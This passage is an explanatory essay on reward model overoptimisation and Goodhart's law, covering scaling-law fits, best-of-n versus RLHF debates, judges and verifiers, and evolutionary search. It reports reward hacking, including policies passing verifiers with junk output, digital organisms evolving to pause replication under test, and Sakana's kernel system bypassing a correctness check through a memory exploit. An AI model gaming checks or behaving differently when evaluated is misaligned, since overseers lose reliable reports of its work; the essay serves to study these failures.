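The researchers estimated *a* and *b* from the data, separately for each method. A larger *a* means a faster gain at the start, and a larger *b* means an earlier peak.

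For example, if a = 1 and b = 0.2 in the first formula, the gain peaks at 1.25 standard deviations of the gold score, when d = a/(2b) = 2.5. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so d reaches 2.5 when n is about 1,400. The gain then declines slowly as n increases. It is still 1.16 at n = 60,000 and reaches zero at about n = 200 billion.

The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1), and its gain falls to zero at about 2.7 times that distance, whereas the best-of-n gain falls to zero at exactly twice its own peak distance. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right very close to d = 0, because its slope there is infinite.

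Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula by trial and error when they had seen results only up to n = 1,000. The formula then predicted their new results up to n = 60,000 well, which is a real success for a curve chosen this way. But the test only extended d from about 2.4 to 3.2, so it provides little evidence about much larger values of d, where the formula implies unlimited losses.

Results for single questions are much less regular than the averages. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the answer that a small proxy model scored highest out of 10 was "A sponge". The highest-scoring answer out of 100 was about a tornado, and the highest out of 30,000 was about a pothole. The gold model scored the pothole slightly above the sponge (0.55 against 0.48), although the sponge is the right answer. The gold model is also a proxy for human judgement, and the paper's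 curves don't include any mismatch between the two, a limitation stated in the paper.

### What moved the peak

Larger reward models produced higher peaks. In reinforcement learning, the coefficient a hardly depended on the reward model's size, while b shrank steadily as the model grew. More data helped too, though less predictably. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on four times as many comparisons helped, but repeating the same comparisons four times didn't.

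Gao and colleagues compared language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and found no sign that the larger, more capable model exploited the proxy faster. It started with better answers and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was about the same. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

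A KL penalty didn't help either. It let the model reach a higher proxy score at a given divergence but didn't change the gold score there, so it acted like stopping training early. The paper warns that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

Reinforcement learning also needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same improvement. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score rather than against KL divergence, the two methods looked much more similar, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak. KL divergence is therefore a reasonable measure of optimisation strength within one method but a poor one for comparing methods.

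### Can the curve identify the variant?

Gao and colleagues matched parts of their curves to the four variants of Goodhart's law. They linked a to regressional Goodhart. The proxy score rises roughly in proportion to d, so the difference between its slope and a could measure how much optimisation goes into selecting noise. They attributed b, and therefore the fall, mostly to extremal Goodhart, because optimisation moves answers away from those the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

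"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" expected causal Goodhart to look like regressional Goodhart. Suppose informative answers tend to be both long and good, so the reward model learns to reward length. Choosing longer answers then adds length without adding information, and the gold score lags behind the proxy much as it would with noise. By Garrabrant's test, best-of-n shouldn't cause causal failure at all, since it doesn't alter any answer. The paper ruled out adversarial Goodhart on the assumption that its models weren't capable enough to manipulate a reward model, and warned that the curves might break down for models that are.

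Independent, bell-shaped noise can't explain the fall on its own, but the cause need not be extremal. Rare glitches can make best-of-n results rise and then fall, and so can bell-shaped errors that vary more among bad answers than among good ones. Fitting the formula to those cases would also give a positive b. The formula's two terms describe the shape of the curve and need not correspond to separate causes.

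Best-of-n is also hard to classify as extremal, because the reward models were trained on answers from the same language model that best-of-n samples from. The answer it selects is rare, but it comes from a familiar distribution. An answer that comes up once in 1,400 draws may well be unlike anything in the training data, so we can call the case extremal, but only as a matter of degree. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself, so it can lead to answers from outside that distribution.

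A better way to test what causes the fall than looking at the shape of the curve is to change the conditions and see whether the fall goes away. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) starts from the idea that unfamiliar answers cause the fall, so it uses a pessimistic form of best-of-n that lowers an answer's score when the reward model has less basis for judging it. In its experiments, performance rose and then fell as n grew under ordinary best-of-n, but kept improving with the penalty. This supports the extremal explanation, although the penalty would also help if ordinary errors were largest on unfamiliar answers.

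Measured accuracy can also fall because responses are cut off before they reach an answer. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained a model on yes-or-no legal questions with a hand-written reward for citations, legal jargon and length. Accuracy dropped from 50% to 7%, largely because the share of responses containing a readable answer dropped from 90% to 11%. The reward favoured more words than the 256-token limit allowed, so responses grew to the limit and lost the answer, which came last. Among the roughly 35 responses that still included an answer, 66% were right, compared with 56% of readable answers before training.

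If truncation explains the result, the failure is causal, because raising the proxy used up space that the answer needed, much as the content recommender used up resources that its other attributes needed. A higher limit might then have prevented most of the damage. Sahoo and Shenk haven't tried one, so they can't rule out that the model learned to avoid answering.

### Repeating the experiment

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* reports a similar experiment from 2025, with 44-million-parameter proxies and 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. In some runs the gold score rose and then fell as n increased. In others it fell as soon as n exceeded 1, and in a few it stayed flat or dropped at moderate n and then climbed at high n. Gao and colleagues' formula can't produce the last two patterns if a and b are positive. The rise and fall was more pronounced when a quarter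 of the training labels were noisy and when the proxy had learned from fewer comparisons.

A rise and fall is common, but whether it happens depends on how good the particular reward model is and where its mistakes are.

Aouad and colleagues ran a larger version in 2026, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and n up to 8,192. Gao and colleagues hadn't found a rule for the effect of more data, but in this version the peak gain in gold score roughly followed the square-root-of-logarithm rule from Aouad and colleagues' theory as the number of comparisons rose from 600 to 300,000. The rule still fitted fairly well when a third of the labels differed from the gold model's true ranking. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted about as well, so the exact form is uncertain. The rule predicts the height of the peak, but not how far the gold score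 falls afterwards.

### Accurate judges and useful judges

Developers increasingly use generative reward models, which are language models that write a verdict, sometimes after reasoning about it. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) tested them on creative writing. A policy wrote two stories, a judge picked the better one, and training made the policy more likely to write stories like the winner. A 32-billion-parameter evaluator trained on Reddit votes served as the gold model.

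Judges that reasoned before giving a verdict agreed with the evaluator more often on a fixed set of human-written stories, but they were usually worse for training. In seven of eight matched comparisons, judges that gave only a verdict led to a higher peak rating. With judges and policies of 4 billion parameters, the policy trained against the reasoning judge peaked at a rating of 803 and then fell to 501, while the policy trained against the verdict-only judge peaked at 961. A policy trained against an off-the-shelf reasoning judge, which was much less accurate, still ended higher than 501, at 542.

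The reasoning judges were trained differently from the verdict-only ones, so reasoning may not explain the difference in their results. The evaluator was also a verdict-only model, with the same kind of training as the judges that did well, so it may miss the same errors they do. A limited follow-up with a different evaluator was inconclusive. The experiment still shows that a judge's accuracy on a fixed test set is a poor guide to how it will perform once a policy is optimising against it.

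*reWordBench* (2025) took examples from a popular test on which leading reward models scored 95% or more, and changed them in ways that should not affect the right ranking, such as paraphrasing. The models' performance fell substantially, in many cases to below chance. This suggests that optimising against a reward model can fail partly because the policy's wording changes constantly during training and can drift by accident into wording that the reward model misjudges.

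Some methods train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that these methods degrade in a similar way at high KL divergence.

A better grader helps. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and scientific questions, using a grader to decide which of the criteria listed for each question an answer met. They compared a weak grader with a strong one and checked both against a panel of three leading AI models.

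Under the weak grader, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of newly credited medical criteria early in training and 65% later. Under the strong grader, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. Results also diverged on a separate medical benchmark, where scores under the weak grader peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of their gain, while scores under the strong grader were still rising at the end.

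The weak grader made mistakes more often as training progressed, but the kinds of mistake hardly changed. Throughout training, it gave answers credit for meeting half of a two-part criterion, implying a claim without stating it, or being on the right topic. The policy seems to have increasingly exploited mistakes the grader was already making, which looks more like regressional than extremal Goodhart. However, categories this broad could hide new kinds of exploitation.

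The strong grader did not fix another problem. Judges who used the criteria preferred the trained model, but judges who compared the answers without them preferred the original. Training had made answers more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. The criteria mostly covered whether something was present, so a grader could apply them perfectly and still reward a worse answer.

### Learned verifiers and execution checks

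In mathematics and programming, a program can often check the answer, which removes much of the grader's error. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) compared several ways of checking mathematical answers during training. A language model fine-tuned as a verifier did well on a fixed test, but the policy learned to pass its check with a single character such as "{" or with long meaningless text, and training collapsed. Training with a rule-based checker stayed stable. Unlike the rubric example, this failure is clearly extremal, because the outputs the verifier wrongly accepted looked nothing like answers.

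A policy can exploit a reward model without getting worse at the real task. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) studied process reward models, which score each step of a solution. Policies trained on them reached nearly perfect scores while their actual accuracy stayed the same, and some of the gain in score came from style.

In *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) compared a learned verifier with an execution check. Each task has a hidden four-step program built from operations such as "add 1" and "square". A candidate program's true score is the share of eight input–output pairs it gets right. The execution check runs every candidate and keeps the best. The learned verifier scores candidates without running them, using a linear formula based on counts of operations and neighbouring pairs of operations.

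With one draw, both methods averaged 0.08. At N = 2,048 draws, the execution check reached 0.83. The learned verifier's choices peaked near N = 512 and then fell to 0.10, even though the scores it gave them kept rising.

The experiment compares a perfect measurement with a deliberately crude one, so it doesn't show whether better verifiers would collapse too. The execution check uses the same eight pairs that define the true score, so it has no error, and optimising against it could only improve that score. The learned verifier was trained on just 1,000 labelled programs per task.

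Reddy M and Karmakar ran a larger replication with about 10 billion possible programs. They predicted in advance that the crude verifier would collapse again, but reported that its choices levelled off instead. They scored 0.191 at N = 256 and 0.184 at N = 4,096, a difference that could easily be chance. A stronger verifier was still improving at N = 4,096, where it reached 0.36.

Even without a collapse, an imperfect verifier needs many more draws than an exact one. In the bell-curve model, a verifier whose scores correlate at 0.5 with the goal needs about 2,800 draws to match what an exact check achieves with 16.

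They also tested AI judges that read code without running it. As N rose from 2 to 32, the score of the weaker judge's choices fell from 84% to 73% of the score that the execution check achieved. But this ratio would fall even in the bell-curve model, where the goal never stops rising, so it isn't evidence of overoptimisation. They also write that selection alone produces large errors, because the most overrated of 32 honest attempts scored on average 0.53 higher with the judge than in the tests. This isn't good evidence either, because they found those programs by comparing the judge's scores with the test results. Best-of-n takes the program with the highest judge score, which would often be a different one.

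The paper's most useful experiment trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on Python problems for 400 steps, with four sources of reward. Three used a simple reward model, which was either left unchanged or refitted every 25 steps using a tenth of the latest programs.

| Source of the reward | Final reward | Best test score during training | Final test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, never updated | 0.615 | 0.617 | 0.063 |
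| Reward model, refitted to an AI judge's labels | 0.530 | 0.635 | 0.288 |
| Reward model, refitted to test results | 0.528 | 0.665 | 0.397 |
| The tests themselves | 0.460 | 0.687 | 0.460 |

The first row clearly shows overoptimisation, with the highest final reward and the lowest test score. Refitting prevented much of the drop in test score, especially with real test results. Gao and colleagues had calculated that retraining the reward model k times during optimisation should add b·d·log k to the gold score, if a and b stay the same each time. The refitted runs agree with the direction of that prediction but don't test the formula.

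The last row shows that a falling test score isn't enough to demonstrate Goodhart's law. That model's reward was the test score itself, so it had no proxy to exploit, yet its score fell from 0.687 to 0.460. Training may have been unstable, and the "best" column picks out the luckiest stretch of each run, which exaggerates every decline. Comparing final scores across rows is fairer, and by that measure the frozen reward model lowered the test score by about 0.40, not the 0.55 that its own peak suggests. Each figure comes from a single run, so the smaller differences between rows could change if the runs were repeated.

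Even an exact check covers only the properties it tests. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), models decide cases under a written policy and cite reasons for each decision, and a program can verify both. A reward based only on the decision distinguished faithful explanations from unfaithful ones no better than chance, and within a few steps it gave the models nothing more to learn from. A more lenient check on the reasons led models to pad their explanations with extra citations.

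## Filtering a model's outputs compared with retraining it

Best-of-n and reinforcement learning can both raise a reward model's score until the answers get worse, but only reinforcement learning changes the model that produces the answers. Retraining could therefore lead to causal failures that filtering avoids, even when both methods use the same reward model and reach the same average score. AI safety researchers disagree about whether this makes filtering safer.

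### Selection and control

Abram Demski's essay *Selection vs Control* divides optimisers into two clusters. A selection process can try any option and gets feedback on each one. Trying one option doesn't make another better or worse, and only the final output matters. A filter is the simplest example. A control process takes a single path through the world, and every step matters. Demski's example is a heat-seeking missile, which corrects its course as it flies but can't go back and try another route.

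Many systems do both selection and control. A chess program considers a huge number of moves without consequences, which is selection, but it can't take back a move in the real game, which is control. Demski also admits that the boundary is blurry. A gambler facing several slot machines can pull any lever at any time, as in selection, but can't undo the result of each pull, as in control.

Manheim used this distinction to ask where each variant of Goodhart's law does the most harm, using a rocket as an example. Engineers first select a design and flight path, mostly in simulation, where failures have no lasting effects. A guidance system then controls the real rocket in flight. Manheim argued that regressional and extremal failures are especially harmful in selection. For instance, a search for the most fuel-efficient path might pick a slingshot around the sun that kills the astronauts. Causal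 failures seemed more important in control, because an action that changes how the system works may be irreversible, and the controller then keeps steering by a model that no longer applies.

Selection can also accidentally change the conditions under which later samples are tested. In Manheim's example, engineers mean only to sample rocket designs, but they test so many that the debris endangers later tests.

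In reply, Demski tentatively proposed restricting Goodhart's law to selection, except perhaps for the causal variant. A selection process has explicit feedback that we can compare with the true goal. With a controller, we often have to guess from its behaviour what it is "trying" to do, so it's unclear what the proxy is. If a controller does contain an explicit objective, the controller probably uses it to search for plans, which is also selection. Demski soon backed away from this and said only that applying the four variants to controllers is more complicated.

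The retreat seems right. Suppose someone installs a heater directly below its thermostat. The heater warms the sensor and switches off while the room is still cold. The system does no search, but it has a proxy (the sensor's reading), a goal (a warm room) and a textbook causal failure. The goal belongs to the person who installed the heater, so we don't have to attribute one to the thermostat.

Retraining a language model is selection in Demski's sense, not control, because developers can run the training again or restore an earlier version, and they mostly care about the final model. Demski also counts gradient descent, the usual training method, as selection. But gradient descent selects among models, while best-of-n selects among one model's answers. Changing the model can alter the process that made high-scoring answers good, even if the outside world stays the same.

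### The case against retraining

The main debate took place in December 2022. In *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is “good”*, Buck (2022) wrote that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) didn't seem worse than prompting or filtering as a way to get a model to use its abilities helpfully. RLHF trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly.

A commenter called davidad disagreed, with an argument in four steps:

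1. Human raters make systematic mistakes. For example, they prefer an impressive-looking fabrication to "I don't know".
2. A model trained to predict internet text preserves some of the correlations in that text, such as the tendency of well-reasoned-looking passages to be coherent and consistent with other facts.
3. Reinforcement learning pushes the model to break these correlations if that raises its ratings.
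4. Filtering keeps the correlations, so an answer that passes is more likely to have the qualities that raters thought they were selecting for.

Buck accepted the first two steps and was unsure about the others. Erik Jenner later illustrated the third with two positively correlated bell-curve quantities, X and Y. Drawing 1,000 pairs and keeping the one with the highest X will usually give a high Y too. But changing the distribution so that X is typically that high may not increase Y at all, if the change affects only X.

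When a proxy X and the true goal Y have a correlation of 0.7, the draw with the highest X out of 1,000 has an average X of 3.24 and an average Y of 2.27. Moving the average of X to 3.24 directly leaves the average of Y at 0. The difference in Y comes entirely from how the optimiser raised X.

### Truth and persuasiveness

Sam Marks, working with Eric Neyman and Drake Thomas, built a model in which retraining ruins a goal that filtering improves. A language model contains three components. A tries to be true and persuasive, B tries only to be true, and C tries only to be persuasive. They produce independent, bell-shaped quantities a, b and c, with averages μA, μB and μC and standard deviations σA, σB and σC. The language model gives the components weights α, β and γ, which can't be negative and must add up to 1. Each output then has

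- truth: T = αa + βb
- persuasiveness: P = αa + γc

The developers want truth but can measure only persuasiveness.

Filtering leaves the weights alone. By the regression formula, each extra point of persuasiveness among the selected outputs raises expected truth by Cov(T, P) / Var(P). The only thing T and P share is αa, so their covariance is α²σA². The variance of P is α²σA² + γ²σC². The slope is therefore

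α²σA² / (α²σA² + γ²σC²)

This is positive whenever A has any weight, so harder filtering for persuasiveness always increases expected truth.

In this model, retraining changes the weights but not the components. Average persuasiveness is αμA + γμC, which is highest when all the weight is on whichever of A and C has the higher average. If that is C, the trained model is highly persuasive and its truth score is exactly zero.

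To compare the methods at the same proxy score, suppose the weights start at 1/3 each, all three standard deviations are 1, and μB is 1. The slope is then 1/2.

| Method | Average persuasiveness | Average truth if μA = 1 and μC = 2 | Average truth if μA = 2 and μC = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Best of 36 | 2 | 1.17 | 1.5 |
| Retrained model | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The first truth column is the case Marks had in mind. In the second, component A is more persuasive than C, and retraining produces more truth than filtering, so retraining isn't generally worse in this model. Retraining strengthens whatever causes high scores, which may or may not be the part designers want, while the effect of filtering depends only on what high scores are correlated with.

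Marks also pointed out that filtering can require too many draws to be practical. If μA is 1 and μC rises to 5, the retrained model has an average persuasiveness of 5. Matching that with best-of-n would take more than five billion draws per answer.

### Is the model too limited?

Paul Christiano objected that the result depends on a limit built into the example. Because the weights must add up to 1, the language model can't increase A and C together. Best-of-n avoids this limit by drawing many outputs and keeping one in which a happens to be high.

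Removing this limit changes the result. If each weight can take any value from 0 to 1, training sets both α and γ to 1. With the numbers in the first truth column, average truth then rises from 0.67 to at least 1. The exact value depends on β, which has no effect on persuasiveness.

Marks answered that even with unrestricted weights, the language model couldn't match the distribution that filtering produces, because it can only add the three components together. But he agreed that he didn't know how much a real model's abilities compete with each other. Christiano was also most worried about this part of the example, since it leads directly to the conclusion that retraining makes outputs more persuasive but less true, while filtering improves both.

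A real network can probably strengthen several abilities at once, so the strict trade-off looks unrealistic. But training still puts no pressure on the network to keep an ability that doesn't affect the score, such as B in the example.

### Training with a KL penalty

Buck's first reply to davidad was about training with a KL penalty. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show what this kind of training aims at. Let π₀(x) be the original probability of an answer x, r(x) its score and λ the weight of the penalty. The best possible model gives each answer the probability

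π\*(x) = π₀(x) × e^(r(x)/λ) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. In Bayesian terms, the original model is the prior and the score acts as evidence.

*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof. Rearranging the formula gives r(x) = λ × [ln π\*(x) − ln π₀(x) + ln Z]. Substituting this into the training objective gives, for any model q,

average reward − λ × KL(q, π₀) = λ ln Z − λ × KL(q, π\*)

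The first term on the right doesn't depend on q. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when q equals π\*, so π\* is the best model.

Best-of-n also multiplies each answer's original probability by a number that depends only on its score. Both methods make high-scoring answers more common, but neither changes the mix of good and bad answers at a given score. If 70% of the original model's answers with a score of 8 are true, 70% of answers with that score are still true after best-of-n or ideal KL-penalised training. By Garrabrant's test, neither method produces causal failure, because the answers at each score are the ones that would have occurred naturally.

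In the truth-and-persuasiveness example, filtering and retraining match exactly. For bell-shaped quantities, multiplying by e^(P/λ) raises average persuasiveness by Var(P)/λ and average truth by Cov(T, P)/λ. Truth therefore rises by Cov(T, P)/Var(P) per unit of persuasiveness, which is also the slope for filtering. With λ = 2/9, average persuasiveness rises from 1 to 2 and average truth from 0.67 to 1.17, the same averages as with the best of 36.

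The penalty preserves correlations because breaking them takes the model further from its original distribution. In Jenner's example, raising the average of X by 3.24 and letting Y follow gives a KL divergence of 5.2. Raising X by the same amount without moving Y gives 10.3, because a high X with an ordinary Y was rarer in the original distribution. Jenner said he hadn't had the Bayesian result in mind when he first agreed with davidad, and that it made him much less sure.

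### One sentence with a huge false score

KL-penalised training can still do worse than filtering, for a different reason. LawrenceC imagined a million ordinary sentences with scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and one bad sentence with a false score of 100,000. A filter that accepts only sentences scoring above 99 lets through about 10,000 ordinary sentences and the bad one, so the bad sentence appears about once in 10,000 outputs.

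LawrenceC thought it would be very tricky, perhaps impossible, to set a KL penalty that works as well. A calculation suggests that it is impossible:

- With λ = 1, the ordinary sentences would average 99 if they were the only ones. But the bad sentence has a weight of e^100,000, so the trained model produces almost nothing else.
- Keeping the bad sentence down to one output in 10,000 requires a λ of about 21,700. At that setting, a sentence that scores 100 becomes only 0.5% more likely relative to one that scores 0, and the ordinary sentences still average about 50.

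Filtering does better because it ignores how far a score exceeds the cut-off. If the developers cap all scores at 100, KL-penalised training with λ = 1 also produces the bad sentence about one time in 10,000. LawrenceC mentioned this cap, which works here because the false score is far outside the normal range. The cap wouldn't help if the false score were 99.9.

In this example, training made the bad sentence common without breaking any correlation. The sentence was always possible and always overrated. This is a small version of Kwa and colleagues' result about heavy-tailed rewards.

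Filtering can also do worse than retraining. Suppose that every sentence scoring above 99 is false and every other sentence is true. A filter that accepts only scores above 99 then produces only false sentences, with an average score of 99.5. KL-penalised training with the same average score produces false sentences 86% of the time, because its scores are more spread out. Buck's final position allows for both cases, since he claimed only that we can't tell which method is worse at a given score without knowing how scores and true values vary together.

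### Does real training reach the ideal?

The reassuring result is about the best possible model under a KL penalty, which training may not find. Korbak and colleagues note that a network might be unable to represent the ideal distribution, and they distinguish choosing the wrong target from approximating the target badly. Filtering and training can both fail in the first way. davidad's argument still has force for the second, because a network that can't represent the target may learn a shortcut that breaks a useful correlation. Marks expected the ideal distribution to be rather strange, and didn't think a trained model would necessarily approximate it well.

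A retrained model also has to generalise from the answers sampled during training, whereas best-of-n scores every candidate before choosing one. If a network learns to sound confident from a few thousand rated answers, it may also sound confident on questions where confidence is no longer correlated with accuracy.

The strength of the penalty also matters. davidad observed that a tiny penalty does nothing to prevent causal failure, while an enormous one stops the model from responding to feedback, which he saw as a trade-off between helpfulness and safety. LawrenceC replied that filtering involves the same trade-off, because a strict enough cut-off also causes problems. His point holds for extremal failure, but a stricter cut-off never changes what the answers at a given score are like.

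The equivalence disappears without any penalty. Korbak and colleagues show that the optimal model then produces only the highest-scoring answer, even if the reward is perfect. In practice, developers may stop training long before that point, and stopping early worked about as well as a KL penalty in Gao and colleagues' experiments. But a model whose training stopped early hasn't reached any optimum, so Korbak and colleagues' result doesn't establish that it has kept the original correlations. Christiano thought training without a penalty looked quite similar to filtering in practice, and wasn't sure which was worse.

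### Filtering as hard as training

Jenner raised a different doubt about davidad's argument, suggesting that filtering may look safer only because people rarely filter hard enough to match a retrained model's scores. Matching those scores might require selecting such extreme answers that the correlation breaks down anyway. LawrenceC said that reinforcement learning regularly finds sentences to which the original model gave a log-probability of −30 or lower. Best-of-n would need around 10 trillion draws to search that far, and LawrenceC didn't think the result would clearly be safe.

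davidad expected extremal failure to be a minor problem for answers to questions. It would require that the answers people like most can't also be the most useful, and he thought that some answers would be both. Jenner wasn't convinced. If raters prefer simple answers because they feel surer about them, and the simplest answer to a hard question tends to be wrong, then the very highest ratings will go to wrong answers. Jenner's point is the stronger one, because the existence of an answer that is both popular and useful doesn't mean a filter will select it. The filter would need some reason to prefer it to equally popular useless ones.

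Rohin Shah thought that filtering might have worse extremal problems than retraining, because it can raise the score only by selecting ever more unusual outputs from the same model, while retraining can change how the model produces answers. Shah also doubted that causal and extremal failures are separate categories. For instance, retraining a model to be more persuasive changes the cause of its high scores and also leads to unfamiliar answers.

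Developers can still reasonably prefer filtering when choosing from a modest number of samples gives good enough answers, but filtering may not stay safer than retraining at the scores that retraining can reach.

### What experiments have compared

During the debate, Buck cited the 2022 experiments by Gao and colleagues, in which proxy and gold scores had a similar relationship under best-of-n and reinforcement learning. This is evidence that retraining doesn't add a large failure of its own, at least for those models. The result also made Marks sceptical of his own example. Overoptimisation occurs with best-of-n too, and a model in which filtering always helps can't explain that.

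davidad answered that the experiment measured the wrong gap. He distinguished a learned reward model, a person's quick approval, and the verdict that a research group would reach with unlimited time and assistance. In his view, the experiment compared the first with a stand-in for the second, while he worried about the difference between the second and the third. This is a good objection. If a retrained model learned to exploit mistakes that human raters make, and the gold model had learned the same mistakes, the gold score would go up.

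Newer experiments don't settle the matter either. The formula that Aouad and colleagues fitted in 2026 covers both best-of-n and tilting, but tilting reweights the original model's answers without retraining it, so the theory of reweighting predicts this agreement. Their theory also limits how much any method can improve the average true reward. If true rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, a divergence of K from a model that has no information about them can raise the average by at most σ√(2K). At K = 2, neither filtering nor retraining can gain more than two standard deviations. This limit doesn't show which method does more damage.

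*The Best of N Worlds* (2025) studies retraining and filtering used together. After reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, best-of-n worked less well for large n. A likely reason is that the trained model's answers had become more alike, so the filter had less to choose from. This loss can occur even when the reward is accurate, so it isn't necessarily an instance of Goodhart's law. To address it, the paper proposes training the model on the highest score among k draws instead of the average score. In coding tasks, this made the model better suited to best-of-n.

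To test davidad's claim directly, researchers could retrain one copy of a model and filter the outputs of another, using the same reward model for both. They would stop both at the same average score, then give the answers to experts with enough time to find mistakes that ordinary raters miss.

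## Evolved programs and coding agents that exploit fixed tests

Human raters make mistakes that a language model in training may learn to exploit. A fixed test, such as a physics simulator or a set of checks on a program's output, has flaws too, and evolutionary search can exploit them without understanding the test.

An evolutionary algorithm scores a population of candidates with a "fitness function", copies the high scorers with small random changes, and repeats. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, collected 32 anecdotes from more than 50 researchers who work with such algorithms, including these four:

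| Intended goal | Score | What evolved |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated creatures that move across land (Karl Sims, 1994) | Average speed over ten simulated seconds | Tall, rigid creatures that fell over, some with a somersault |
| A repaired sorting program | Whether the numbers in the output are in order | A program that always returned an empty list |
| Programs that produce a target output | Closeness to the target, which was stored in files | A program that deleted the files, after which every program got full marks |
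| Software that brakes landing aircraft smoothly (Robert Feldt, 1997) | Partly, low mechanical stress | Forces so large that they overflowed the simulator's arithmetic and counted as zero |

Lehman and his co-editors chose the anecdotes from 90 submissions as a "greatest hits" collection, so we can't infer from them how often this happens. The researchers could usually fix the problem. Sims, for example, let each creature settle before measuring its speed, and his creatures eventually evolved real ways of moving.

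### How blind variation finds a flaw

An exploit can take over a population only if small random changes can produce it, it scores well, and its first carriers leave copies.

Suppose each generation has 1,000 new candidates, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of containing the mutation that produces the exploit. The exploit then appears after about 100 generations on average. If it needs two such mutations at once because neither helps alone, it takes about ten million generations. But if the first mutation already raises the score, it spreads through the population, and the second appears after about another 100 generations. Sims's creatures had a gradual route of this kind, since a slightly taller body falls slightly faster. Walking, by contrast, needs limbs and a controller that work together. Lehman and colleagues write that exploiting a loophole is often functionally simpler than achieving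 the intended outcome.

An exploit only has to outscore the other candidates in the current population, not the best possible legitimate solution. Early in a run, few candidates do anything useful, so even a crude exploit can win. Feldt expected his problem to take many generations, but nearly perfect scores appeared almost immediately.

A new exploit can still die out by chance. If candidates with the exploit average two offspring each while others average one, and offspring numbers follow a Poisson distribution, a single carrier has about an 80% chance of starting a line that lasts. If the line lasts, it grows from one in a thousand to half the population in about ten generations. An exploit with only a 1% advantage has about a 2% chance of lasting.

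The program that deleted the target files gave competing programs perfect scores too, so it had no advantage over them. It didn't need one, because a single run was enough to make the score useless for distinguishing good programs from bad ones.

That failure is causal because the program acted on the metric itself, like a teacher who changes the grades. The other three failures are mainly extremal. Sorted output is a good sign when a program returns all its numbers, and speed is a good sign when a creature isn't tall enough to gain it by falling. The aircraft simulator resembles the anemometer that misreads strong winds, since its arithmetic worked for ordinary forces but failed for enormous ones.

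Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, argued that similar behaviour in reinforcement learning comes from a misspecified task, not from a flaw in the learning algorithm. They describe a simulator bug as a failure of abstraction, in which the designer relies on a false assumption about the world. The same failure could occur outside a simulator if a designer wrongly assumed that a real city's traffic system had no software bugs. They also point out that a slight misspecification may do no harm with a weak algorithm, while a stronger algorithm finds an intricate solution that the designer never intended.

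### Organisms that played dead

One of the anecdotes looks much more like deception. Charles Ofria was studying self-replicating digital organisms and wanted to stop mutations from making them replicate faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused and measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment. If the mutant replicated faster than its parent, the system eliminated it.

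Replication rates stayed flat for a while and then began to rise. Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and that organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs. He randomised the inputs to match the normal environment, but rates kept rising because some organisms now performed the tasks that sped up their replication only some of the time. An organism that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and could then replicate faster outside it. Ofria solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each line of descent in the normal environment.

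These organisms had no representation of the test or the evaluator. They had a response to certain inputs, and the test removed the organisms that lacked it. Selection alone can therefore produce behaviour that hides something from an evaluator.

### When language models write the mutations

Random mutation improves computer code slowly, so newer systems keep the evolutionary loop but have language models propose the changes. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced a system that writes kernels, small programs that run on graphics chips. As Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025) describe in *The AI CUDA Engineer*, the system first translates an operation from PyTorch, a standard machine learning library, into a working kernel. In each later round, language models see up to five earlier kernels that passed the correctness check, ordered from slowest to fastest, and propose four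 new ones. The system checks the new kernels' results against PyTorch's and times them.

Sakana announced speedups of 10 to 100 times for common operations, although the median speedup was 1.52 times among the 186 of 250 tasks where its kernels at least matched PyTorch. A Twitter user, @main_horse, then helped the company discover that some of the results were false. According to the revised report, the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code that let it avoid the correctness check "in a small percentage of cases". In a public statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (Halfacree, 2025), Sakana said this happened "in a number of cases" and that the system could also find other exploits in the benchmark's tasks. The company apologised and strengthened its evaluation code.

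The loop could easily spread such a flaw. A kernel that skips work runs faster, and once it has avoided the correctness check, the loop can use it as an example in the next round. Sakana's account doesn't establish whether any of the language models recognised the flaw, but the loop would have kept the kernel either way. The failure is causal because the kernel bypassed the step that tied a good score to a correct program.

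*Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, a September 2025 follow-up by Lange, Sun and colleagues, found a different problem with the speedups. A newer version of the system averaged a 3.13x speedup on 200 tasks from the same benchmark, but the average fell to 1.49x when the researchers excluded tasks they considered contaminated. Some of these tasks had outputs so close to zero, or so uniform, that a wrong program could pass. More often, the PyTorch version used for comparison was inefficient.

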